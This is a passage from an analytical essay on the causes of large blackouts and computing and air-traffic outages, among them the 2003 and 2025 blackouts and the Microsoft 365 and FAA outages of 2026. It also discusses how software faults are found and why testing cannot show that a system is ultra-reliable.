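The investigators concluded that the wider blackout would not have happened if FirstEnergy had cut off 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron before the Sammis-Star line disconnected. That is about a fortieth of the 61,800 megawatts eventually lost. The amount needed grew quickly as more lines failed, so an earlier cut could have been smaller.

Cutting off customers on purpose is called *load shedding*. FirstEnergy had no automatic scheme for it and few switches that let its operators do it quickly from the control room. The operators had learned the job on ordinary days and had never practised for an emergency on a simulator. So the remedy was physically possible, but they were unlikely to use it.

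It is less clear whether working alarms would have prevented the blackout. The operators would have learned at 15:05, an hour before the cascade, that the Harding-Chamberlin line was out. But other control rooms had working alarms and did not stop the blackout. MISO's system registered the disconnections, but its operators missed them because the display showed which switches had opened, not which line was lost. AEP and PJM, the coordinator for the region next to MISO's, recognised one overload. They spent the remaining minutes arranging a 350-megawatt cut in power trades, unaware that the Hanna-Juniper line was already out. The investigators later calculated that this cut would have made little difference.

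Trimming the trees would more likely have prevented the blackout, since the three large lines failed at loads they should have been able to carry. It would also have been far simpler than anything the control rooms could have done that afternoon.

A capable AI system in place of FirstEnergy's operators might have noticed from the raw measurements that lines were out of service. If it had depended on the alarm program, it would have been as poorly informed as they were. It would also have needed permission to black out part of Cleveland on its own judgment, and FirstEnergy, which had done little to prepare its staff to do this, might not have given software that authority.

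The Task Force attributed the blackout to long-standing institutional weaknesses and warned against blaming a single physical deficiency. A shortage of reactive power, which supports voltage, was "an issue in the blackout, but it was not a cause in itself". The investigators looked for the organisations whose job was to anticipate such problems. They grouped the causes into four: FirstEnergy and its regional reliability council had not understood how vulnerable the Cleveland area was, FirstEnergy's staff did not know the state of their system, the company had let trees grow too tall, and the regional coordinators had not provided effective support.

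This approach has its own bias, because someone who looks for neglected duties will find organisations at fault. But in their account of the afternoon, the investigators count the computer failures and the tree contacts as the most important causes. In the formal list of causes, they describe the computer failures as missing procedures, such as FirstEnergy's lack of a proper test to show that its monitoring tools worked after a repair.

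### From voluntary to mandatory rules

The North American Electric Reliability Council (NERC) had already written reliability rules for the industry by 2003, and after the blackout it identified seven violations by FirstEnergy and the two coordinators. But NERC depended on the industry it was supposed to oversee and had no power to penalise anyone. Some of its rules were so vague that FirstEnergy could interpret them to permit inadequate practices, and it had no rule about trees.

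The Task Force's first recommendation was therefore to make the rules mandatory, with substantial penalties. It suggested that clear, enforceable standards might have prevented the blackout from starting. FERC, the American federal energy regulator, set out a reliability policy within days of the report, but Congress had to pass the Energy Policy Act of 2005 to make reliability standards binding on the whole industry. The first set became enforceable in June 2007, with penalties of up to $1 million a day, and included a standard on vegetation near transmission lines.

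Large blackouts still happened after the rules became mandatory. On 8 September 2011, an experienced technician at a substation in Arizona was following a written list of switching steps to isolate some equipment. He had read the steps back to a control room operator before starting. While arranging help for a later step, he wrote the completion time of one step beside another further down the list. When he looked at the list again, he thought he was further along than he was and skipped two steps. The switch he opened next drew an electric arc, and a 500-kilovolt line disconnected. Eleven minutes later, about 2.7 million customers in southern California, Arizona and Mexico had no power.

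This was a simple human error, and a machine working through the same list would probably not have made it. But the grid was supposed to survive the loss of any single line. The joint inquiry by FERC and NERC, published in 2012, found that operators had not been running the system in line with this rule, partly because they knew too little about neighbouring networks. A storm or a faulty relay could have disconnected the same line that afternoon, with much the same result.

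### Ninety seconds in Spain and Portugal

The Spanish and Portuguese blackout had almost the opposite physical cause. Voltages in Spain were too high and its lines were carrying too little power, whereas Ohio had low voltages and overloaded lines.

Voltage depends largely on *reactive power*, which flows back and forth between the supply and the electric and magnetic fields of lines and machines without doing useful work. Lightly loaded lines produce reactive power, which raises the voltage. Generators can keep the voltage down by absorbing reactive power, and so can *shunt reactors*, large coils that operators connect when the voltage is high.

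ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) is the official account of what went wrong. Readers might suspect bias because ENTSO-E is the association of Europe's grid operators and the Spanish operator, Red Eléctrica, had an expert on the panel. However, the 49 members also included national regulators, and two experts from grid operators in unaffected countries led the work.

In the half hour before the blackout, power flows and voltages in the Spanish grid swung back and forth. An analysis of the panel's findings in the trade magazine POWER lists two episodes, from 12:03 to 12:08 and from 12:19 to 12:22. Such swings can grow until parts of the grid separate, so operators in Spain and France followed an agreed procedure, reducing exports from Spain and reconnecting lines within the country.

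ENTSO-E's panel judged that these measures had worked, but EPRI, an American research institute for the power industry, described the plan as relatively ineffective. The measures also raised the voltage, because less power was flowing over more lines and each line carried less. Voltage had been low at times during the swings, so the operators had disconnected some shunt reactors that they would need a few minutes later.

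At 12:32 the voltage, still within its limits, started to climb. Over the next 48 seconds, large wind and solar plants reduced their output by about 500 megawatts. Most of them ran at a fixed power factor, so they absorbed reactive power in proportion to the electricity they produced. Cutting output therefore reduced the reactive power they absorbed, just when the grid needed them to absorb more. Rooftop solar panels also began switching themselves off.

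At 12:32:57 a transformer near Granada disconnected because its voltage was too high, and the grid lost 355 megawatts of generation. At 12:33:16 two substations near Badajoz disconnected, and the grid lost another 727 megawatts. It lost a further 928 megawatts in the next two seconds. Each plant that disconnected stopped absorbing reactive power, which pushed the voltage higher and caused more plants to disconnect. By 12:33:19 the Spanish and Portuguese grids were losing synchronization with the rest of Europe, and two seconds later the alternating-current lines to France had disconnected.

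Synchronism was lost 22 seconds after the Granada transformer. An operator would have needed that long just to work out what the first alarm meant. According to Digital Substation, Spain lost 25,638 megawatts and Portugal 5,900, which was all of the demand in both countries.

Overvoltage protection, which is meant to save expensive equipment from damage, disconnected those plants automatically. The devices generally followed their settings, but the panel found that many of the settings were wrong. Some plants disconnected at voltages they should have tolerated, and some did so instantly, without the short delay that would have let a brief spike pass. Other settings complied with the rules but did not suit the grid. Spain allowed its 400-kilovolt network to reach 435 kilovolts at times, but some plants only had to stay connected up to that same voltage, which left no margin.

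Spain and Portugal also had automatic load shedding, the safeguard that FirstEnergy lacked. It worked as designed but did not help. The designers had prepared for a shortage of generation, which lowers the grid's frequency until cutting off customers restores the balance. Here the original problem was high voltage, and cutting off customers tends to raise the voltage further because it reduces the load on the lines. This resembles the accidents Leveson describes, because the designers had planned for the wrong danger.

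### Who was responsible

The panel's members said their report did not assign liability, which is a matter for the national authorities. They described a combination of factors and no single root cause. pv magazine nevertheless read the findings as dividing responsibility among Red Eléctrica, the owners of conventional and renewable plants, and the regulations they all worked under. This is a fair reading, because the panel criticised practices in each of these areas.

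Two months after the blackout, Red Eléctrica (2025) had reported that its own reactors and other voltage equipment had operated correctly, and that some power plants had failed to control voltage as the regulations required. The panel partly agreed, finding that several conventional plants had not met a rule that their reactive power should match a target at least 75 percent of the time. The rule carried no financial penalty.

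But the panel also found that only about 58 percent of Spain's shunt reactor capacity was connected at 12:32. Operators had to switch the reactors by hand and didn't have time to connect the rest. According to pv magazine, they also had no live display of the gap between the reactive power the grid needed and what the plants were providing.

The owners of wind and solar plants could reply that Spanish rules had required them to run at a fixed power factor. According to PV Tech's *Over-voltage triggered Iberian blackout*, the authorities changed the procedure on 12 June 2025 so that renewable plants could help control the voltage. The change came six weeks after the blackout, which suggests that the old rule had not been technically necessary.

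The blackout also started a political argument, raising doubts about Spain's dependence on renewable energy and its plan to close its nuclear plants (Maturana and Blackburn, 2026). The panel's simulations showed that more *inertia* would not have kept Spain and Portugal in step with the rest of Europe. Inertia is the resistance to sudden changes in frequency that comes from heavy rotating machines, and critics of wind and solar power often point out that these sources provide less of it. Larger reserves for absorbing reactive power could have prevented the cascade.

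Some of the early disconnections remain unexplained. Distribution companies had no production data for generators smaller than one megawatt, mostly rooftop solar, and several plant owners told the panel they had no fault records. Two solar equipment makers volunteered data that partly filled the gap. The missing records make it hard to say how much each group contributed, though the order of the large disconnections is well established.

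Once the cascade began, only an automatic system could have acted quickly enough to stop it. This is a strong argument for automation, but not necessarily for AI. The panel recommended better voltage control by generators, better monitoring, corrected protection settings and a wider margin between normal and dangerous voltages. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* describes these solutions as technology that grid companies can already install. AI might have been more useful in the half hour before the cascade, by predicting that the measures against the swings would leave too little protection against high voltage. To predict this, it would have needed an accurate model of how the plants would behave, including the ones with the wrong settings.

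ENTSO-E called the event the first of its kind in Europe. Balkan Green Energy News reported in April 2026 that a separate ENTSO-E panel had also traced a blackout in North Macedonia to overvoltage.

### Counting the causes

As with the nuclear incidents, the share of human error in a blackout depends on how far back analysts trace the causes. The Task Force's four groups of causes contain 14 items, counting the trees as one, and all of them are inadequate studies, tools, procedures, standards or maintenance rather than mistakes that individuals made that afternoon. The analyst who forgot the trigger and the operators who dismissed the phone calls appear only in the timeline of the day, and the race condition isn't on the list of causes either. Someone counting from the list alone would conclude that neither operators nor software faults had caused the blackout, even though the timeline includes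 plenty of both.

ENTSO-E's panel gave a similar account. Its slides cover eight factors, including the narrow voltage margin, the behaviour of different kinds of plants and the manual switching of reactors. The closest thing to operator error is the operators' decision to reduce exports and reconnect lines, which followed an agreed procedure.

The causes also tend to recur. The Task Force compared the 2003 blackout with earlier large outages in North America and found the causes "strikingly similar", according to ACHR News (2004). Grid companies had therefore known about many of these weaknesses for years, and a better way of finding them would have helped only if somebody had acted on the results.

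Large blackouts are too rare to give reliable percentages, but protective devices operate often enough to provide useful statistics on their failures. NERC collects reports of *misoperations*, in which a device disconnects something it should have left connected or fails to disconnect something it should have. Its 2013 analysis attributed about 65 percent of them to three causes: incorrect settings, logic or design, which was the largest; relay malfunctions; and communication failures between devices. Most misoperations do not lead to a blackout, so these figures do not measure how often protection failures cause one.

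An incorrect setting is a human error, but an engineer usually made it long before anything failed, so replacing control room operators with AI would not correct it. Software that checked thousands of settings against the rules and each other might find many such errors, including the kind that disconnected Spanish plants too early. But if a company also let the software choose the settings, one wrong assumption could end up in every substation it owned.

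## What caused the large computing and air-traffic outages

Cloud companies already run identical software on thousands of machines. In November 2026 a fault copied across many of them cut Microsoft 365 users off from their email for almost a day. A few hours after Microsoft restored service, an unrelated network failure stopped flights from taking off across the United States. The evidence on both outages is weaker than the evidence on the blackouts, because most of it comes from the companies and officials involved.

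### Microsoft 365, 12 to 13 November 2026

Requests from Microsoft 365 users pass through *gateway* servers on their way to services such as email and Teams. In July 2026 Microsoft began installing a fix written specifically for these servers. According to Charles Lamanna, a Microsoft executive quoted in ITPro's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026), the fix spread worldwide over several weeks and ran for more than three months without any sign of trouble.

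The fix contained a latent fault that, under some workloads, caused *lock contention*, in which many tasks queue for a shared resource. This tends to be worse on newer machines because they have more cores and can run more tasks at once. Microsoft had run load tests, but mostly on weaker machines with fewer cores, and with traffic that differed from what the gateway later received.

At 01:07 UTC on 12 November (El Cronista, 2026, citing Microsoft's full report), an automated system moved Teams traffic from a separate gateway system to the main one, which also served Exchange Online, the email service. Microsoft keeps two gateway systems so that services can switch between them, and moves like this are routine. But nearly 14 percent of the main gateway's capacity was already out of service after an unrelated problem the day before. According to Lamanna, the remaining servers could have coped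 with that loss if the Teams traffic had not been added. About 15 hours after the move, American traffic reached its daily peak and the servers began to stop responding.

Microsoft's traffic management then sent users to the servers that still worked, as designed. The extra load triggered the same fault in more servers, and in less than two hours more than 80 percent of them were unresponsive. If 100 servers share a load equally, losing 14 raises the load on each of the others by about 16 percent, and losing 80 raises it to five times the usual level. The outage was both a cascade and a common-cause failure, since every server had the fault and the redistributed load triggered it.

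Microsoft divides the gateway into regions and thousands of smaller units, which should have kept the damage local. iTnews' *Microsoft says three-month-old bug behind global M365 outage* reports that this isolation failed "due to a separate issue", which Lamanna did not describe. This omission is important because containment is the main protection against faults that testing misses.

Users lost service from 16:20 UTC on 12 November until 16:10 the next day, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Apologises for Massive Global Outage and Reveals Three Factors*. Microsoft needed the first three hours to establish that the problem was unavailable servers rather than a surge in traffic. Its rollback tools could not quickly undo the faulty change because it was months old, so engineers had to write an update that restored the old code.

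Installing the update was slow because each server had to come out of service, restart, receive the update, restart again and rejoin the others. Waiting traffic overloaded servers as soon as they came back, and some failed again. Microsoft had not designed its automatic recovery for such a broad failure, so engineers worked through large blocks of servers, in some cases more than half a region at a time.

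Teams, SharePoint and OneDrive recovered sooner than Exchange Online, which couldn't switch to the other gateway system as they did. The earlier Teams move had also added to the load on Exchange Online.

Microsoft found no permanently lost business messages. It had set Exchange Online to keep trying to deliver mail for 48 hours instead of 24. But the outage also affected services outside business, including email and online reporting at some British police forces. The National Police Chiefs' Council advised people with urgent concerns to phone instead.

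No published account mentions an operator error that day. Microsoft also ruled out a cyberattack and the use of AI tools, according to El Cronista. People had written the faulty fix and chosen the test machines months earlier. Replacing the staff on duty with an AI system might have shortened the three hours of diagnosis, but there were few staff mistakes for it to avoid. Microsoft's planned remedies are mostly design changes. Windows Central's *Microsoft reveals how a hidden software defect spiraled into a global Outlook* (2026) lists smaller failure zones, divided gateway capacity and a different way of moving Teams traffic during failures.

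### The ground stop of 13 November 2026

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) runs air traffic control in the United States. A contractor, L3Harris, owns and operates the network that carries radar data and radio communications to the FAA's controllers. L3Harris has been replacing the network's old copper lines with optical fibre, including at a remote radio facility in El Dorado, Arkansas.

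FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford told a House subcommittee on 1 December what investigators believed had caused the ground stop, according to FedScoop's *Improper configuration, installation led to FAA nationwide ground stop, administrator says*. An L3Harris technician tried to install a new router on 21 October, failed and suspended the work. He returned on 13 November and again had difficulty, because a fault in the primary fibre line that he didn't know about kept the router from configuring itself properly. Bedford said the technician "ultimately forced it through". The router then set off a flood of signals that spread from a backup copper line through the network.

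The flood was about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds, according to FAA figures in MeriTalk. TechRadar's *The US grounded all domestic flights for four hours* describes this as little trouble for a modern network, but the FAA's older equipment became unstable. A device that L3Harris had installed about three weeks earlier at a radar site in Amarillo, Texas, also started flooding the network.

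From about 3:30 p.m. Eastern time, the instability spread to 17 of the 22 en-route centres, which direct aircraft flying at high altitude. Controllers had intermittent radar and radio signals. At times the problem affected both their primary and backup lines, according to the Los Angeles Times' *FAA leader faces Congress as contractor says incompatible routers caused nationwide ground* (2026).

The FAA stopped departures nationwide at 3:54 p.m. and allowed them again at 8:15 p.m., according to IBTimes UK's *FAA Investigates Routers in Two States After Nationwide Flight Halt*. About 3,500 aircraft were in the air when the stop began, and all landed safely. Some radio frequencies and radar feeds kept working. Airlines cancelled about 12,500 flights that day, though not all because of the ground stop.

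The stop was a safeguard. The FAA had unreliable information, so it suspended most of its service to protect the people already flying. Software could follow the same rule, but some consequential systems can't stop safely. A grid company that cuts the power, for example, may endanger the people it serves.

The network stabilised after L3Harris blocked El Dorado and Amarillo. The FAA also disabled the broadcasting function on more than 60 similar routers as a precaution, which suggests it feared they had the same fault.

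Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy, whose department includes the FAA, had to explain to senators why the work took place on a busy Friday afternoon. He said his department had expected such a remote site to have little or no effect on national airspace, according to KSL's *Duffy says better oversight of contractors needed to prevent air traffic control*. Earlier experience seemed to support that expectation. Senator Maria Cantwell noted that 68 previous installations had caused no trouble, according to AVweb's *Duffy Grilled Over Nationwide Ground Stop*.

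But 68 installations is a small number. If one in 100 caused a serious disruption, there would still be about an even chance of completing all 68 without one. L3Harris's programme covers more than 3,600 routers, so at that rate it would cause about 36 disruptions.

### Who caused the ground stop

The evening before Bedford testified, L3Harris published its own explanation, which was that two incompatible types of router had produced a flood of messages and that a recent change from copper to fibre had made the incompatibility worse. Juniper made the newly installed device, and its owner, Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE), said the device had "functioned as it was configured to by the installer".

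| Who gave the account | Cause named | Who would have to change something |
|---|---|---|
| The FAA administrator | A bad configuration and a forced installation on a faulty line | Mainly the contractor |
| L3Harris, the contractor | Two incompatible types of router | The maker of one of the routers |
| HPE, the manufacturer | The settings the installer chose | The contractor |

All three accounts could be true. The device may have followed its settings exactly, the settings may have been wrong for that part of the network, and other routers may have been unable to handle what it sent. The accounts differ over which condition was abnormal, and each company named a cause that somebody else would have to fix. Bedford blamed the installation but also said that he took full responsibility, according to *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling* (Hanson, 2026).

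The parties disagree about what the device was. AVweb's *L3Harris Says It Has Identified Cause of Nationwide FAA Outage* reported that HPE's chief executive, Antonio Neri, called it a "circuit to packet" platform rather than a router. Neri also said that its multicasting feature, which sends the same data to many destinations, was switched on although the device's job there didn't require it. L3Harris had asked "the router manufacturer" for a software change without naming the company, and HPE said it was not that company, according to Burke (2026), in *L3Harris Technologies*.

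That company was Cisco, whose routers the flood had overwhelmed. Hindustan Times' *Trump Administration Turns Up Heat on Contractor Behind Nationwide Ground Stop*, a Wall Street Journal report, describes Cisco's analysis. Cisco found that L3Harris had put devices with a broadcasting feature enabled at the edge of the network, although they were better suited to its centre. It also said that L3Harris had prolonged the disruption by detecting it late. Cisco and HPE are competitors, so their agreement makes the account somewhat more credible, but both have an interest in blaming the installer.

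Duffy supported much of this at a Senate hearing on 2 December. He said the equipment was not defective and that L3Harris had configured it in a way that made data loop around the network. He emphasised poor monitoring more than Bedford did, and the faulty fibre line less. He also admitted that the FAA's oversight had fallen short, according to ABC News' *Transportation Secretary to reveal cause of nationwide ground stop to Senators* (2026).

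On the same day, Duffy asked his department's inspector general to investigate L3Harris and audit the FAA's supervision of it. MeriTalk's *Duffy Seeks Probe of FAA Contractor After Nationwide Ground Stop* also reports that Duffy said L3Harris had not handed over its network logs, while the company said FAA officials had been reviewing them at its headquarters since 14 November.

Bedford told reporters that the FAA has also been unable to interview the technician, according to The Straits Times' *L3Harris refuses to turn over logs from November ground stop issue*. The technician's reasons affect how to classify what he did. If he thought the router would stabilize once it was running, he made a mistake in Reason's sense. If he knew that a procedure required him to stop, he committed a violation. If no procedure covered the situation, the more useful finding would be the missing procedure,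 which is a latent condition.

L3Harris's predecessor had a similar failure in November 2009, when a router upgrade disrupted air traffic. Hanson reported that the inspector general traced the failure to a router a technician had misconfigured. The FAA also found that a system meant to alert engineers to overloaded routers had failed, so the engineers, like FirstEnergy's operators in 2003, had no warning.

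### Amazon in 2025 and CrowdStrike in 2024

According to Amazon's published summary, the Amazon Web Services outage of 19 and 20 October 2025 began with a race condition in software that manages internet addresses. Programs look up the address of DynamoDB, a database that many other services depend on, in the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's address directory. One program regularly drew up a new plan of the addresses to list there, and three copies of another program, running independently for redundancy, applied the plans.

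One copy fell far behind while applying an old plan. Another finished applying a much newer plan and began deleting outdated ones. The slow copy had checked at the start that its plan was newer than the one in force, but this was no longer true when it reached DynamoDB's main regional address. It replaced the new plan with the old one, which the other copy then deleted as outdated. This removed every server address from DynamoDB's entry and blocked further automatic updates.

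Engineers had to correct the entry by hand. DynamoDB was working again in about three hours, but other Amazon services that depended on it did not fully recover until the afternoon of 20 October. This race could not have happened with only one copy of the program, though a single copy would have left Amazon exposed to simpler failures. The outage illustrates Perrow's warning that safety devices add new interactions to a system.

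On 19 July 2024, a new file sent to CrowdStrike's security software caused Windows computers to crash. The software runs deep inside Windows and receives frequent files describing new threats. According to CrowdStrike's own analysis, one type of file had 21 fields, but the code supplied only 20 values to compare with them. Earlier files had accepted anything in the last field, so the software never needed the missing value. The new file required it, and Windows crashed when the software tried to read it.

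A checking program had approved the file because it was also built on the assumption that there would be 21 values. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but Microsoft estimated it had affected 8.5 million computers. Many crashed each time they started, so staff had to repair them by hand. CrowdStrike had sent the file to all its customers at once, and it later introduced staged releases for such files.

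### What the counts include

Famous outages are a poor guide to how common each cause is, so researchers have also classified larger sets of failures. In *Why do Internet services fail, and what can be done about it?* (2003), Oppenheimer, Ganapathi and Patterson studied three large internet services. Operator error was the largest cause of failures at two of them, and most often it was a configuration error. The researchers counted only mistakes by the staff who ran the services as operator error, and classed programmers' mistakes as software faults.

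In *Why Does the Cloud Stop Computing?* (2016), Gunawi and colleagues studied public reports of 597 outages at 32 internet services between 2009 and 2015. More than half of the outages had no published cause. Of the causes they could identify, they classified about 4 percent as "human", 10 percent as configuration, 16 percent as upgrades and 15 percent as bugs. Counting configuration as human error raises the human share to 14 percent, and adding upgrades and bugs raises it to 45. The share caused by operators is probably between the narrow and wide counts, because an upgrade can fail through an engineer's mistake or a fault in the new software. The companies also chose what to publish, and a software bug may be less embarrassing to admit than a careless employee.

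The Uptime Institute, which advises data-centre owners, publishes a more recent survey. Its 2025 outage analysis found that power problems were still the leading cause of serious data-centre outages. For outages that respondents attributed to human error, 58 percent cited staff who had not followed procedures, up from 48 percent a year earlier. This survey too counts faulty procedures as human error. The figures depend on managers' reports, and managers may more easily notice that someone ignored a procedure than that the procedure was unworkable. The survey also covers data centres rather than the software running in them, so it provides little evidence about faults like Microsoft's.

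Under the 2003 definition, the Microsoft outage would be a software failure and the forced installation in El Dorado would be an operator error. El Dorado would be harder to classify under Gunawi's categories, since it could belong under upgrades, configuration, network or human. The Uptime Institute's classification would depend partly on whether the technician had broken a procedure, and the FAA has not yet been able to ask him about that.

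## How software faults are found, and what testing cannot show

Microsoft had load-tested the fix that later cut off its email users, and CrowdStrike had put its faulty file through a checking program, but both companies missed the faults that caused the failures. Engineers have several good methods for finding faults, and different methods catch different kinds. It is much harder to establish how many faults are left, and testing alone cannot show this for systems that must almost never fail.

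### Reading the code

In a *code review*, programmers read a colleague's code before it goes into use. *Static analysis* tools automate part of this job by examining code without running it and flagging patterns that often indicate a fault. Both methods can find faults in parts of a program that rarely run. But reviewers may share the author's wrong assumptions, and a tool finds only the patterns its designers thought of.

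*Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures* (Yuan, Luo and colleagues, 2014) examined 198 serious failures picked at random from developers' records of five widely used data systems. Forty-eight were catastrophic, meaning all or most users lost access or data.

The developers had expected problems such as a failed disk or network connection. When one occurs, one part of the program signals it and another part, the *error-handling code*, is supposed to deal with it. In 92 percent of the catastrophic failures, the program signalled a problem that needn't have been serious, and faulty error-handling code turned it into a disaster. Bad error handling played a part in only 25 percent of the other failures.

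Many of these mistakes were basic. In 35 percent of the catastrophic failures, a reviewer or a simple tool could have spotted the fault without understanding the system. Most often the code ignored the problem or only recorded it. One programmer had left a log message and the note "TODO" where the handling should have been. A rare restart later left jobs hanging on a cluster of 4,000 machines, and a user complained of having to log in to each one. In another 23 percent, any test that ran the error-handling code would have exposed the fault. Together, these simple checks could have caught 58 percent of the catastrophic failures, or about 28 of the 48.

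Yuan and colleagues wrote three rules to catch the most basic mistakes and built a static-analysis tool that applies them. The tool flagged 121 new bugs and 379 bad practices in nine systems, even though their developers already used other fault-finding tools. Developers fixed or confirmed 143 of these.

The 58 percent figure partly reflects hindsight, because the researchers already knew which code had failed. A team checking in advance would have to test all of its error-handling code, which is a large but finite amount of work. The sample also came from records of software bugs in systems that store and process data, so it is weak evidence of how often outages in general have such simple causes. In 34 percent of the catastrophic failures, the faults were complex, and the developers had not foreseen the situation at all.

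### Running it, and breaking it on purpose

*Testing* means running a program on chosen inputs and comparing the results with the right answers. It can expose faults that reviewers overlook, but only under the conditions that testers try. Of the 198 failures, 77 percent required more than one event, such as starting a service and then changing a setting, and the order usually mattered. A system that can receive 100 kinds of events has a million possible sequences of three.

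Once developers knew the sequence of events behind each failure, they could reproduce 77 percent of the failures with a *unit test*, a small test of one part of the program, and almost all of them with three machines or fewer. A company therefore doesn't need a full-size copy of its system to expose most faults, but it still has to guess which events to combine.

About a quarter of the failures also depended on timing, so the right events did not always trigger them. The worst involved two processes interfering with each other. Adding a single line to record what the program was doing could change the timing enough to hide the fault. Lock contention, the kind of fault behind the Microsoft outage, was easier to reproduce, so tests on newer machines with realistic traffic might well have found the Microsoft fault.

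In *fault injection*, engineers deliberately cause failures, such as disconnecting a machine or making a disk report errors, to see whether the rest of the system can handle them. This tests backup equipment and error-handling code that ordinary tests rarely reach. If FirstEnergy had stopped its alarm program on a quiet day, it could have learned that the operators would get no warning that the program had failed.

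Fault injection can also miss faults. The developers of Hadoop, which includes two of the five systems in the study, already had their own fault-injection tool, but it did not catch these failures. Some faults do harm only if the system is already in a rare state when something breaks, and 38 percent of the failures occurred only in systems that had been running for a long time. Yuan and colleagues suggest working backwards from each piece of error-handling code to a test that would trigger it, rather than injecting faults at random, which may not reach that code.

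### Proving the code correct

*Formal verification* is a mathematical proof that code meets a written specification. Engineers first state precisely what the program must do, such as "never read a value that isn't there". They then prove, usually with the help of software, that the code satisfies this for every input the specification allows, including inputs that tests miss because nobody thought to try them. A proof of that rule might have prevented the CrowdStrike crash.

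But a proof shows only that a program meets its specification. If the specification sets February at 28 days every year, an engineer can prove the program correct and it will still get 29 February wrong. This is an example of Leveson's point about wrong requirements. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, add that people and tools make mistakes in proofs. A proof also concerns a formal description of the product and its surroundings, which may not match the real ones. They expected better techniques to reduce the mistakes but not the risk of a mismatch.

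Littlewood and Strigini returned to the subject in a 2011 newsletter article, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, and found that the tools had improved. But nobody was collecting figures on how often a property that engineers had "proved" turned out to be false, so it was hard to say how much confidence a proof deserved.

### Releasing it gradually

Some faults appear only in real use. In a *staged release*, a company first gives new software to a small share of its users or machines, watches for trouble, and then extends it to more. If something goes wrong, the company *rolls back* to the previous version. This limits the damage even from faults that nobody understands yet.

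The method works best on faults that show up quickly. If a fault crashes a machine once in 10,000 days of operation, a company that tries the new version on 100 machines for three days has about a 3 percent chance of seeing a crash. On a million machines, the same fault would cause about 100 crashes a day. A fault that needs a rare combination of load and lost capacity may go undetected through every stage, as Microsoft's did, and by then the old version may be hard to restore. Rolling back also can't undo what the software has already done, such as deleting a patient's only records.

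### How long a clean record has to be

After all this work, a program may run for a long time without failing. If it fails at random at an average rate of λ failures per hour, the chance that it will run for T hours without failing is e^(−λT), which is about 5 percent when λT equals 3. So after T hours with no failure, one can say with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below 3/T per hour. If the true rate were higher, the chance of running that long without a failure would have been less than 5 percent.

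| Failure rate to rule out | Failure-free hours needed | With one copy running | With 1,000 copies running |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in 1,000 hours | 3,000 | 4 months | 3 hours |
| One in a million hours | 3 million | 342 years | 4 months |
| One in a billion hours | 3 billion | 342,000 years | 342 years |

The last row is a real target. According to Littlewood and Strigini, the most frequently quoted requirement is that critical systems on airliners have fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours, although that rule formally excluded software faults. They point out that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft meeting this requirement would still have about a 10 percent chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

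The vendor of FirstEnergy's alarm software claimed it had run for more than three million hours without the fault appearing. By the 3/T rule, this supports a rate below about one failure in a million hours, or one in 114 years for a single control room. But more than 100 utilities used the software. If each ran one copy continuously, a rate of one in a million hours would mean a failure somewhere about once a year. The alarm failure during the blackout was therefore consistent with the software's earlier clean record.

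The vendor's manager, Mike Unum, doubted that more testing would have found the fault. Peter Neumann of the research institute SRI International disputed that such faults are inevitable. He told The Register that makers of critical systems ignore a large body of research on building reliable software. Both could be right, since careful design might have prevented a fault that testing was unlikely to reveal.

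The 3/T rule also assumes that the hours of testing resemble the hours of use. An alarm program on a quiet grid rarely has to handle the flood of alarms that comes in an emergency, so a million quiet hours may show almost nothing about how it would perform then. When Littlewood and Strigini wrote in 1993, nobody had a method for testing a program in one environment and predicting its reliability in another.

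### Two arguments that testing falls short

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli looked for ways to avoid impractically long tests. They began with a system that is allowed to fail on only one in a billion ten-hour flights. If it failed at that rate, engineers testing 10,000 copies at once would wait an average of 114 years to see one failure.

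Butler and Finelli then considered *reliability growth models*. Engineers repeatedly test a program until it fails and repair it, then use the lengthening gaps between failures to predict how reliable it has become. Butler and Finelli applied this method to data from an experiment with six programs. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98 percent to less than 0.1 percent after five repairs. If the trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 repairs. But each remaining fault would cause failures more rarely than the last, and finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years.

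Butler and Finelli did find an exception, because testing takes less time when a system makes few decisions and each one is quick to test. About 16 days of testing could show that a program meets the same standard if it handles one input a month and each input takes a tenth of a second to test. This may be encouraging for safety systems that act only in an emergency. But testers would have to produce about 14 million realistic emergencies and know the right response to each one, and Butler and Finelli note that checking the answers often takes much longer than running the program.

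Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion by asking how much confidence a failure-free record justifies. If someone starts with no opinion about a program and it runs for 1,000 hours without failing, there is an even chance that it will run for another 1,000. To have an even chance of a billion failure-free hours, they would first need to see a billion. If they want an even chance of a million hours but test for only 1,000, they must be almost that confident before the test begins.

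Removing faults has diminishing returns, because testers tend to find the most troublesome ones first. In one command-and-control system, the total testing time up to the 40th failure was 22 times the expected wait for the next failure. By the 130th failure, it was 70 times. Data from some large systems showed that about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, possibly a worse one, so the hours run before the repair become weaker evidence of reliability, and the program needs a new period of running without failure.

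### What else can justify confidence

Besides a program's test record, engineers may know who wrote it, how simple its design is, whether similar products have worked and what somebody has proved about it. Littlewood and Strigini agree that all of this should count as evidence, and that some very reliable products contain complex software. American telephone switches reportedly met a limit of three minutes of downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990. However, it is difficult to know in advance that a new product will be very reliable.

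Past success gives only limited assurance that new software will be extremely reliable. Suppose a company has used the same method for ten projects, and all ten products were extremely reliable. For someone with no prior opinion of the method, the chance that the next product will also succeed is 11 in 12. The remaining 8 percent chance of missing the standard is large for a system that is supposed to fail no more than once in a billion hours. The calculation also assumes that the new project resembles the old ones, and nobody has a good measure of how similar two pieces of software are.

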